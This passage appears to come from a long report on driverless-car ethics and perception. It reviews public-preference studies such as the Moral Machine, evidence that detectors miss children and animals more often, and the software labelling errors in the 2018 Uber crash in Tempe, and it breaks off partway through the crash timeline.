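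A much less controversial reason to treat children differently is that they are small enough to be hidden by parked cars and may run into the road without looking or turn back halfway across. A child at the kerb is more likely than an adult to be in front of the car two seconds later, so the car should drive more slowly and leave a wider gap, even if a child's death and an adult's count as equally bad. In the planner's formula, the child's behaviour changes the probabilities, $P(s)$, while the argument from years of life would change the penalty for hitting the child, $c(a,s)$.

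Slowing down for a group of children at a bus stop does not treat anyone as worth less. It delays passengers by a few seconds and makes any adults nearby safer too. The same reasoning supports extra caution around anyone else whose movements are hard to predict, such as a drunk person.

A car that ignores age when scoring deaths can still treat people differently by age, because older people are often frailer. Lin assumes that whichever victim the car hits will die, but at a lower speed the grandmother might be much more likely to die than the girl. A planner that counted each death equally would then steer towards the girl, which some people will find unacceptable.

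Another reason to protect small children is that they are less to blame than adults for running across a road against a red light, because they can't understand the danger. This is a reason not to hold a child's mistake against her, but it doesn't show that her life counts for more than that of an adult who is crossing properly.

These disagreements rarely affect what the car should do about the small figure between parked cars. The car should brake fully for an adult or a child in the road, even with another vehicle close behind. Giving children extra weight would matter only if saving a child meant steering towards an adult, and the objections to swerving already count against that.

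### What players of the Moral Machine chose

The largest attempt to find out what the public thinks was the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues launched in June 2016. Users saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed. They chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had between one and five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby, a homeless person and pets.

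Users played in sessions of 13 dilemmas, with two each on sex, age, fitness, social status, number of characters, and species, and one that was entirely random. In every dilemma, the software also randomly chose who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a user was very unlikely to see the same one twice. The researchers collected 39.6 million decisions from more than 2 million people in 233 countries and territories.

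Awad and colleagues calculated how much each of the nine factors changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. Users most strongly preferred sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of sparing the young exceeded the chance of sparing the old by 0.49, so users saved the younger group in roughly three out of four dilemmas. They spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often.

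Users favoured children over adults in general less strongly than they favoured the young over the elderly. A single girl's chance of survival was 0.15 higher than that of an adult man or woman. So the figure of 0.49 overstates how much users would favour a child over, say, a parent of forty.

Almost half a million users also answered questions about themselves. Men favoured sparing people over animals somewhat more than women did, by 0.09 on the same scale, and more religious users favoured people more than less religious users did. None of the personal characteristics the researchers examined reversed any of the nine preferences.

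Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. Their Southern cluster, made up mostly of Latin American countries and places with French influence, had a much weaker preference for people over pets. The Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives the project's published scores for four countries, on a scale from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. China scored 0.10 for sparing the young, Japan 0.28, the United States 0.63 and Mexico 0.68. These scores only rank countries against each other, so a score near 0 does not mean that people there would rather save the old.

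Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their participants chose to visit the site and were probably more like keen early buyers of driverless cars than the general public. They also note that their scenarios treated every outcome and label as certain, as the trolley problem does.

That certainty makes the result on animals much less useful than it looks. Choosing a person over a pet when one of them must die is compatible with strict priority, with the discount view, and even with equal consideration, which allows that a person may have more to lose by dying. Someone who thinks a dog's death is half as bad as a person's would make the same choice as someone who thinks the dog's death doesn't matter at all. Engineers therefore can't use the experiment to decide whether to accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of a human death to spare a dog.

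Its format has nevertheless become a standard test. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes giving language models 10,000 such dilemmas and comparing their answers with people's.

### What people did in a driving simulator

Sütfeld and colleagues tested people in a virtual-reality driving simulation instead of showing them a diagram. The 105 participants, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference, wore a headset and travelled down a two-lane suburban road. Two obstacles emerged from a wall of fog, one in each lane. Participants couldn't brake, but they could change lanes with the arrow keys until about 15 metres before impact.

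The 17 possible obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Participants had four seconds to choose in one set of nine trials and one second in another. After excluding four participants, the researchers had 909 trials at each time limit.

They then tested how well simple formulas could predict the choices. In one, each obstacle had a single score, and the bigger the gap between two obstacles' scores, the more likely participants were to save the higher-scoring one. When participants had four seconds to choose, this formula predicted about 92 per cent of their decisions. A cruder formula with only five scores, for an empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups, predicted 91 per cent.

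Participants thus distinguished reliably between people and animals, but the researchers could not confirm that differences within those categories mattered. The boy scored higher than the man, implying a 65.5 per cent chance that a participant choosing between them would save the boy, and the dog scored highest of the animals. But including these distinctions did not improve the predictions enough to justify the extra complexity. Sütfeld and colleagues still expected a larger experiment to find an effect of age.

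Some later writers have made the finding sound firmer than it was. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) lists a priority for younger people among the experiment's results. The researchers who ran the experiment had set out to test whether such distinctions mattered and reported that they could not confirm it, although the scores favoured younger people.

Time pressure made people much less consistent. When one lane was empty, participants hit the only obstacle in 2.8 per cent of trials with four seconds and 12 per cent with one second. These collisions were almost certainly mistakes. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also halved under time pressure. With more time, participants were slightly reluctant to change lanes when the obstacles were of similar value, but this reluctance disappeared when they had to hurry.

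Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that software may be preferable to people when a choice must be made very quickly. The participants' mistakes partly support this, because software that has correctly detected an obstacle and an empty lane won't choose the wrong lane by accident, as a person can by pressing the wrong key. But the experiment gave participants perfect information and tested only their choices, while a real car can also mistake a child for a dog.

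The scores can't serve as moral weights either, although Sütfeld and colleagues suggest using value-of-life scores in real cars. A score in this experiment measures how reliably people choose one obstacle over another. If every participant always saved a person over a dog, the gap between the two scores would grow without limit, even if they all thought the dog's death was half as bad as the person's. To find out how much risk to a person participants would accept to spare a dog, the researchers would have had to vary the risks, for example by asking them to choose between certainly hitting a dog and a 5 per cent chance of hitting a person. They list the effect of different collision probabilities as a question for later work.

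In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared six versions of this kind of moral test, which differed in how abstract they were, whether they used virtual reality, and how much time people had. People made much the same choices in each version. This makes the results less likely to be an effect of the headset, but all the versions could still share a fault.

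### What changed when equal treatment was an option

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) faults the Moral Machine because its users had to choose which of two groups to kill and could not say that the car should ignore age or sex.

Bigman and Gray recruited 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population. They asked about one factor at a time. Half the participants had to choose which group a car should save, and the other half could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, replicating them with a better sample and a simpler method.

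When participants had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did. For children and elderly people, about 80 per cent wanted equal treatment.

The wording may have led more people to choose the equal option, because only the two unequal options mentioned killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it, including 92.6 per cent for sex and 84.7 per cent for social status. The exception was law-breaking, where 53.1 per cent wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only factors such as the number of people at risk over one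 that also considered age, sex and status.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accept that the way people are asked affects their answers, but think Bigman and Gray's wording made equality too attractive. They note that the less flattering wording in the second study cut support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They suggest that an even harsher version would offer a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately.

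They also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who could set a slider for each factor after playing. The midpoint of the age slider, for example, meant that young and old should count equally. The midpoint was the most common choice for sex and fitness, but not for age, where most users still leaned towards the young. They also leaned towards people over pets, more lives over fewer, and pedestrians who crossed legally.

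These answers are weaker evidence than so many answers would usually be. Each slider started near the preference implied by the user's earlier choices, so a user who wanted to give both sides equal weight often had to move it to the middle. The users had also just chosen whom to kill in 13 dilemmas. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among users who had actively moved each slider. This eases the concern about the starting position, but the sample was still self-selected.

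The evidence on children conflicts. When given the option to reject a priority for the young, most people in a fairly representative sample do so, but most players of a popular online game keep it. Bigman and Gray did not ask about animals. Of these tests, only the sliders let people say that a pet should count as much as a person, and most users chose not to.

"Equal treatment" might mean ignoring age, choosing at random, or giving everyone the same chance of survival, and these can lead to different manoeuvres. A participant who ticked the box may simply have wanted the car not to judge people.

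In recent work, Cecchini and colleagues list two complaints about the Moral Machine: its two-way choices are too simple, and it resembles a game. Their own two studies instead use ordinary traffic with no lives at stake, and vary the driver's character, whether the driver obeys the rules, and whether a collision follows. In the first study, 457 professional ethicists judged written descriptions or video clips, and tended to agree even when they favoured different moral theories. In both studies, the driver's character had the most consistent effect on judgements.

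Cecchini and colleagues think this agreement makes it feasible to base driving software on shared moral judgements. They may be right about polite merging and safe following distances, but ethicists who agree about a driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital could still disagree sharply about what a dog's life is worth. Cecchini and colleagues also report that, in other virtual-reality experiments, pavements and crosswalks can make people less willing to sacrifice someone, which fits Lawlor's idea of safe spaces.

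### Should public preferences guide the design?

Sütfeld and colleagues think cars should follow the decisions people make in similar situations. Keeling (2017), in *Commentary: Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objects that what people do in a collision doesn't show what a car ought to do, because panic interferes with a driver's judgement but not an engineer's. He would start from one of the best available moral theories, just as engineers start from a good theory of decision-making instead of copying drivers' habits.

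The part about panic is somewhat weaker now that the later comparison has found similar choices with and without a headset. Keeling's main point still holds, because even a considered preference can be wrong. Bigman and Gray illustrate it by imagining a Moral Machine that forced users to choose between black and white people. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody should program a car to act on it. Social status is a similar case, since users of the real Moral Machine favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, then asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

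Keeling's alternative runs into difficulty with the dog because choosing a moral theory would largely settle the answer in advance. He names utilitarianism and contractualism as candidates. A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being, normally including the dog's. A contractualist looks for principles that people could justify to one another. A dog cannot take part in that, so contractualists disagree about what, if anything, people owe it.

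Awad and colleagues make the more modest claim that officials should use surveys to learn what the public expects, because people who find a car's priorities repugnant won't buy it or tolerate it on their streets. They predict a strong backlash the first time a driverless car sacrifices a child. But they don't want policymakers to treat survey results as final, and they accept that a government may have good reasons to reject a popular preference, as Germany's commission did when it opposed distinctions by age.

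That is a good reason to consult people, but they need to be asked about the choice engineers face. Participants in these experiments were not asked how many dogs a car would have to save to justify one more human death, or whether their answer would change if the person at risk were a passenger, a driver following too closely or a cyclist. People would also need the option of saying that no number of dogs is enough. Those who choose it should then be asked whether they would let the car brake hard for a dog on an empty road, where the risk to people is tiny but never zero.

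## How reliably can a car recognise a child?

A rule that gives children priority protects only the children the software detects. To respond to a small figure between parked cars, the software has to detect it, label it a person and, if the designers want extra caution around children, tell a child from an adult. Most published research tests detectors on individual camera images. Those detectors miss children much more often than adults, and software that tries to label children separately performs even worse.

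### How often detectors miss children

In an early check, the roboticist Martim Brandão labelled 589 pedestrians in a standard collection of photographs as children or adults and compared how well 33 detection methods had found them (*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, 2019). The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults. On average, they missed children about 1.4 times as often, a gap of about 7 percentage points.

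Only about 41 of the pedestrians were children, so missing one more child would raise a method's miss rate for children by more than 2 percentage points. Brandão did all the labelling himself, and the photographs show city scenes, but not from a moving car's viewpoint.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used far more data, all from cameras on cars. It tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian's age, and a third settled disagreements. In total, 19,524 pedestrians were labelled as adults and 591 as children.

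On average the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of the children and 23.8 per cent of the adults, so the miss rate for children was nearly double. The abstract's figure of "20.14% higher" for missed children is the difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points |
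|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

For a child in the road, a detector's miss rate for children matters more than the gap between its miss rates for children and adults, though the gap does suggest that detectors could do better. An engineer who chose the detector with the smallest gap would pick CSP, which misses half the children. Faster R-CNN has a wider gap but misses only about half as many. Brandão noticed the same problem in his comparison, where the most accurate method had a very wide gap but found more children than the next best.

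Both studies counted a pedestrian as missed if the detector drew no "person" box that overlapped the real one by at least half. A miss could therefore mean that the software detected nothing, put the box slightly in the wrong place, or labelled the child as something else. A car might still brake in the last two cases, so the miss rates overstate the danger somewhat.

They also understate it because Li and colleagues used only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall in the image and almost fully visible, so a child half hidden behind a bumper was not counted. The same detectors would probably do worse at spotting a small child between parked cars.

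### Why children are harder to detect

One likely cause is the small number of children in the networks' training images. Children made up 3 per cent of the pedestrians that Li and colleagues labelled. Brandão points out that about 18 per cent of people in France, where his photographs came from, are under 15, and that many of these children are at school when researchers collect pictures.

Li and colleagues checked whether this imbalance explained their result by removing up to 80 per cent of the adults from the test images, and the gap stayed about the same. This suggests that the gap isn't an accident of comparing a large group with a small one. But others had already trained the detectors, so the check can't show whether training on more children would help.

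Children also look smaller. A one-metre child 15 metres away looks as tall in an image as a 1.75-metre adult 26 metres away. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a set of thermal camera images, calculates that a one-metre child would be only 16.5 pixels tall on one camera and 23.3 on another. It bases its benchmark on seeing a pedestrian 50 metres ahead from a car travelling at 100 km/h. This is harder than any case in the US braking standard, which requires cars to brake for pedestrians only at speeds below 73 km/h.

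Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes, which fits the explanation that detectors miss children more often because they appear smaller in the image. A better test would compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, because any remaining gap in detection would have to come from something other than that height.

Brandão suggested that posture might matter too, because children run, play and bend down to pick things up. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, running eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. They worked out each person's posture from the dataset's labels, which mark 17 points on the body, from the ankles to the nose, and record which ones are out of sight.

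The detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together, usually because they were standing still, than for people whose legs were bent or apart. So running may make a person easier to detect. The study has no labels for children and doesn't single out crouching, so it doesn't show whether detectors often miss a child who stoops for a ball.

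The detectors also missed people more often when they were seen from the side, as a child running across the road would be. The miss rate was 3.0 points higher than for people seen from the front and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind.

Hiding the legs raised the miss rate most. It rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points when an ankle, knee or hip was out of sight, compared with 12.2 for a wrist, elbow or shoulder and 4.7 for an eye, ear or the nose. Something that hides a person's hips usually hides the knees and ankles too, so this doesn't prove that detectors rely on legs in particular. The finding still matters because parked cars hide people from the ground up.

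Parked cars hide more of a child than of an adult. A bonnet one metre high covers an adult to about the waist and hides a one-metre-tall child completely. A detector may see the adult's head and shoulders for several frames before the adult steps out, but it can't see the child until the child steps out.

All these rates depend on the detection threshold. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.75, the overall miss rate rose from 1.2 to 10.8 per cent for the Cascade R-CNN detector and from 5.9 to 62 per cent for a small version of the newer YOLOv12.

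### Darkness, rain, fog and glare

In the tests by Li and colleagues, the average miss rate for children rose from 41.3 per cent by day to 63.2 per cent at night. For adults it rose from 18.8 to 37.7 per cent. Rain raised both rates by about 11 points.

Judging from the percentages, the figures for children in bad conditions are based on only about 70 children at night and 20 in the rain. Three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians no longer had a statistically significant age gap in the rain. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias, but the small sample is a better explanation. With 20 children, each child accounts for 5 percentage points, and the average gap was almost the same in wet and dry weather.

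Fog and snow were too rare in the four datasets to test. More images might not have helped much, because fog blurs the outlines that people use to judge a pedestrian's age. There is no direct measurement of glare either. Li and colleagues sorted images by contrast, which glare tends to reduce, and found little effect. The detectors missed 41.6 per cent of children at the highest contrast and 44.4 per cent at the lowest. But they measured contrast over the whole image, so the result is weak evidence of how well detectors find a child with a low sun directly behind.

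A driverless car can still use lidar in the dark and radar in fog, though a small child reflects less radar than a car does. Thermal cameras detect body heat and need no light, so they are useful for finding a child or a dog at night, but less useful for telling them apart.

### Track tests with dummies

Image studies can't show whether a car would stop, so testers pull a dummy in front of a real car on a closed track. The published tests mostly cover automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars.

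In 2019, the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, tested cars' pedestrian detection systems using a child dummy that darted out from between two parked cars. Cars travelling at 20 mph hit it 89 per cent of the time, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Says Pedestrian Detection Systems ‘Perform Inconsistently’*. At night, none of the systems reacted to an adult dummy.

AAA has since tested cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years. An adult dummy crossed in front of cars travelling at 25 mph, by day and at night (AAA, *Full Report*, 2025). AAA made the night tests as similar as possible to the earlier ones, according to its fact sheet, *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the cars avoided the dummy in 60 per cent of night tests, up from none in 2019.

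That is a large improvement in six years, but AAA did not use a child dummy in 2025, so it has no newer figure to compare with the 89 per cent. The test speed was also fairly low. Streetsblog USA (2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of US pedestrian deaths from 2018 to 2022 happened on roads with limits of 35 mph or higher. Streetsblog USA also describes the failed night tests as failures to detect the dummy, but in some of them the car may have detected it and braked too late.

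AAA also dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that roadside mechanics wear. At night, some cars avoided the dummy more often and others stopped detecting it altogether. A reflective jacket makes a child easier for human drivers to see, but parents can't assume that it helps every car's software detect the child.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, tests cars with child and adult dummies. In the daylight test described on its page *Front crash prevention*, a child dummy runs into the road from behind parked vehicles while the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph. In the night tests, adult dummies cross the road or stand near its edge. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* explains that IIHS left children out of the night tests because few child pedestrians die after dark. In the first night tests, in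 2022, most of the cars with the second-best rating avoided a crossing adult with their high beams on but struggled with low beams. For 2026, IIHS requires a good rating in the pedestrian test for its top safety award and at least an acceptable rating for the lesser one.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings for safety, also tests them with a child dummy that runs out from behind parked cars. Both programmes reward carmakers for doing well, but neither can stop a car from being sold.

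FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, is not yet binding. Its test with two parked vehicles uses a child dummy, and the car approaches in daylight at up to 50 km/h (31 mph). Other tests use an adult dummy that crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, by day and in the dark.

None of these American tests covers a child in the dark, where the image detectors did worst. IIHS can reasonably argue for testing the situations that kill the most people. But children walk home in the dark in winter, and a carmaker that designs its system around the tests has little reason to check how well the system detects them.

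### Telling a child from an adult

Some datasets label children separately. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) used one of these, nuScenes, to test how well software recognises rare kinds of object. They scored the software by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. Software scores well on children if it finds most of them and rarely labels anything else "child".

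A detector that used only lidar scored about 87 for adults and 0.1 for children. At this lidar's resolution, a child and a short adult appear as similar clusters of points, and the child's cluster has fewer points. When Ma and colleagues combined the lidar with a strong camera detector, the score for children rose to 32.1 and the score for adults rose slightly, to 89.2. When they ignored cases where the software labelled another kind of pedestrian a child, the score for children rose to 44.7. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), detectors confused the rarer kinds of pedestrian most often with adults.

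Even the combined system scored only 1.5 for children more than 30 metres away, compared with 37.0 for those closer. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in just over two seconds, so a planner that slowed the car only after the system labelled someone a child would often do so too late. The system also took about a third of a second to process each scene on the researchers' hardware, though they hadn't optimised it for use in a car.

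The usual scores for nuScenes don't show this weakness because they merge children, adults, police officers and construction workers into a single pedestrian class made up mostly of adults. A company could therefore truthfully report excellent pedestrian detection even if its software almost never recognised a child as a child.

Researchers don't agree on who counts as a child. Brandão's label stops at puberty. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) uses ages 1 to 16, and others include everyone under 18. A tall fifteen-year-old would therefore be a child in one dataset and an adult in another. But the difference between a five-year-old and a teenager probably matters most for predicting whether someone will suddenly run into the road.

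Ma and colleagues stress that mistaking a child for an adult is a much smaller error than failing to detect the child. A car that brakes fully for any person in its path will brake equally hard whether it labels that person a child or an adult. The label is useful earlier, when a child is still on the pavement and the car could slow down in case the child runs out.

*VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a simulator to test a car that adjusts its driving to a pedestrian's age group. One AI model describes the scene from a camera image. Another uses that description and recent movements to judge whether the pedestrian will give way and whether the person is a child, an adult or a senior. The car keeps margins 1.4 times as large for children as for adults. For example, after stopping, it sets off again only if it is more than 7 metres from a waiting child, or 5 metres from a waiting adult.

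In 60 simulated encounters with children, the time to collision fell below two seconds 4 times when the car gave children larger margins and 10 times when it gave everyone the same margins. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to the system's ability to adapt to age. But they didn't test a car that gave everyone the larger margin, which might have protected the children equally well without recognising any of them. Such a car would make slower journeys, and comparing the two would show how much the age label helps. The simulator also moved the children by its default pedestrian rules, which weren't adapted to how children behave.

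Until software can reliably recognise children at a distance, it is safer to program cars to treat any pedestrian of uncertain age as a possible child, especially near schools and parked cars.

### From research detectors to driverless cars

A detector that misses 26 per cent of children in single images would miss a smaller share on the road, because a driverless car gets many images of the same child. If each miss were independent, the detector would miss a child in five frames running only about once in 800 times. Misses are not independent, because a child who is small and half hidden in one frame is usually still small and half hidden in the next. The true figure therefore lies somewhere between 1 in 800 and 26 per cent, but single images can't show where.

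Benchmarks also count every missed pedestrian equally. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that missing somebody in a distant crowd matters less than missing somebody directly in front of the car. Most of the detectors in the age studies are several years old. Companies such as Waymo train newer ones on their own data and combine cameras with lidar and radar. Brandão listed the lack of lidar and repeated images as limitations of his study.

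Lidar should narrow the gap in detection between children and adults, since a child's body reflects laser pulses whether or not a network recognises it as a person. But lidar can't detect a child behind a parked van, and lidar training data may also contain too few children. No driverless-car company appears to publish separate miss rates for children and adults, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap remains.

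The best-known evidence from inside a driverless car company comes from Cruise, which then ran General Motors' driverless taxis. In November 2023, the news site The Intercept reported that Cruise staff had warned in internal documents that the company's cars might not take extra care around children. After simulating one encounter with a child, staff wrote that they couldn't rule out that a car without a human driver would have hit the child. In a separate track test, a Cruise car detected a dummy the size of a toddler and still struck it with a side mirror at 28 mph.

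A better detector might not have prevented that collision, because the car had already detected the dummy. The error came afterwards, perhaps in predicting the dummy's path or in leaving enough room for the mirror. Pu and colleagues cite industry data in which pedestrian incidents during tests of driverless cars disproportionately involve people whom the software had detected but whose intentions it misjudged. In 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica also hit a child it had detected.

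Cruise replied that it put the highest priority on children's safety and that its cars had never hit a child on the road. It had estimated that such a collision might happen once in 300 million miles, and said it had improved the software since. By then, its cars had driven only about five million miles without a human driver. Even at ten times the estimated rate, they would most likely have hit no children over that distance, so the absence of collisions with children did little to confirm the estimate.

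## How reliably can a car recognise animals, and what happens when the label is wrong?

No driverless-car company appears to publish how often its software fails to recognise a dog or a cat. Public datasets contain very few animals, and detectors do badly on other things that are equally rare, which suggests that they do badly on animals too. A car can avoid much of this problem by braking for anything solid in its path, but a wrong label can still do harm. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, and its software kept changing her label until it was too late to stop.

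### Many shapes and few examples

Animals vary in shape far more than pedestrians, most of whom are upright. A Great Dane is about four times as tall as a dachshund, whereas an adult is only about twice as tall as a toddler, and the same dog looks different when it sits, curls up or runs. A bumper can hide a small animal completely. A car also has little time to track a running animal. A dog running at 8 metres a second crosses a three-metre lane in less than 0.4 seconds, while a child running at 3 metres a second takes one second.

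A network also needs examples to learn from, and the main public datasets differ a good deal in what they label.

| Dataset | Kinds of object | Animals | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 3 common kinds | No label | No separate label |
| Waymo's public dataset | 3 common kinds | No label | No separate label |
| nuScenes | 23 | One label for all animals | Separate label |
| Argoverse 2 | 26 in the usual test | Separate label for dogs | No separate label |
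| COCO (everyday photographs) | 80 | 10 kinds, including dogs and cats | No separate label |

Waymo trains its cars on far more data than it has published, so the missing label says little about what those cars can recognise.

nuScenes, which its makers recorded in Boston and Singapore, has roughly 800 boxes around animals and 2,000 around children, against more than 200,000 around adults. Even those figures flatter it. The labellers marked each scene twice a second, so a dog that stayed in view for ten seconds would account for 20 boxes. The 800 boxes may show only a few dozen different animals.

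Researchers who test detectors on nuScenes usually leave out the animals. Ma and colleagues, who measured how poorly detectors tell children from adults, scored 18 kinds of object but no animals. The nearest evidence is their average score for the six kinds with fewer than 5,000 boxes each: children, strollers, police officers, emergency vehicles, debris, and small personal vehicles such as scooters.

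They compared their system with older detectors and two recent ones: CCF (2026), which combines lidar and camera data in one network, and FOMO-3D (2025), which is designed specifically for rare objects. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100.

| System | Common kinds (over 50,000 boxes) | Rare kinds (under 5,000 boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, lidar only | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CCF | 79.8 | 9.2 |
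| FOMO-3D | 79.9 | 27.6 |
| Ma and colleagues' system | 80.7 | 29.2 |
| The same system, given perfect camera boxes | 85.9 | 73.6 |

CCF, one of the newest detectors in the table, is among the best on common objects but still does badly on rare ones. When Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector's output with correct boxes and labels, the score for rare objects rose from 29.2 to 73.6 (last row), so the lidar had already located most of them but the system had failed to recognise them. The lidar detector found about 89 per cent of all objects when the researchers ignored the labels.

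More examples seem to help. Extra training images from outside nuScenes raised the score for rare objects from 16.9 to 23.5 at one stage of the work. The lidar detector scored 30.2 on rare objects in Argoverse 2, which has more examples of them, compared with 3.5 in nuScenes, although the two datasets' rare kinds aren't the same. Detection also depends on how much the objects under one label vary. The best system scored 45.4 on strollers but only 11.4 on debris, which has no typical shape. A single label for all animals may have the same problem, because it covers many different shapes.

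If the lidar detects something and the camera finds nothing to match, this system multiplies the detection's confidence by 0.4. This makes sense on the benchmark, because lidar alone produces many false detections, but it would be worrying in a real car. An animal that the camera detector had never learned to recognise would lose most of its score, even if the lidar had measured it perfectly.

Detection systems have also had trouble with large animals. Volvo developed an animal detection system in Sweden, where the main danger was moose. In 2017 David Pickett, a technical manager at Volvo Australia, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the system struggled with kangaroos. It used the ground to judge distance, so a kangaroo in mid-hop looked further away than it was, and then closer when it landed.

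The geometry is simple. A camera at height $H$ can estimate the distance to an object from the angle at which it sees the object's lowest point, if that point is on the ground. If the object is really at distance $d$ with its feet at height $h$, the estimate comes out as

$$d_{\text{est}} = \frac{dH}{H-h}$$

If a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo 30 metres away is half a metre off the ground, software that assumes the kangaroo is on the ground would place it about 47 metres away. A leaping dog could cause a smaller error of the same kind. Lidar avoids this mistake because it measures distance directly.

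### Stopping for anything solid

The oldest way to brake for an object without labelling it uses only lidar points. The software removes the points on the road surface, groups nearby points among those that remain, and draws a box around each group. If a group is big enough and is in the car's path, or moving towards it, the car brakes.

An occupancy grid is a related method. The software divides the space around the car into cells, perhaps 20 centimetres across, and keeps a probability that each cell contains something solid. A laser reflection from a cell raises its probability, and a pulse that passes straight through lowers it. If a cell starts at 50 per cent and the measurements' errors are independent, the update is

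$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the latest measurement would suggest by itself. Three measurements that each suggest 70 per cent raise the cell to about 93 per cent. Newer systems use neural networks to fill in the grid, sometimes from cameras alone, and to estimate how fast the contents of each cell are moving.

A third approach trains a detector to find objects in general, including kinds it has no name for. Ma and colleagues' system learns three labels for each thing it sees, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object". The researchers discard the broader labels when they score the system, but a car could keep them. It might then detect an unfamiliar animal as an object even if it didn't recognise it as a dog.

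Any of these methods would make confusing a child with a dog much less dangerous, because the car would brake for the small figure in either case, before the software had classified it.

Small animals are still difficult to detect. Suppose a lidar's pulses are 0.2 degrees apart both horizontally and vertically. At 30 metres they land about 10 centimetres apart, so a cat 25 centimetres high and 45 long reflects about ten of them, compared with 27 for a child one metre tall and 30 centimetres wide. At 60 metres the cat reflects only two or three. Designers also have to make the car ignore very low objects, or it would stop for every bump and flattened can. If it ignores anything under 20 centimetres high, it may ignore a cat lying down.

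Bags and leaves cause the opposite problem. A plastic bag blowing across the road can reflect as many laser pulses as a cat, and a car that brakes hard for every such object will often brake unnecessarily. To drive on safely, the software must label the object and have very strong evidence that the label is right, since the object might be a child.

Labels also help software predict how an object will move. Without a label, it can only project the object's current movement forward. A dog sitting on the kerb and a small rubbish bin are both stationary, but the dog may suddenly run into the road. A car that can't recognise either has to treat them the same way, slowing for both or for neither.

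### How a wrong label contributed to a death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The road was dry and had street lighting. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that when police re-enacted the crash at the same time of night, the driver could see the officer playing Herzberg from at least 194 metres away.

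| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
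| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
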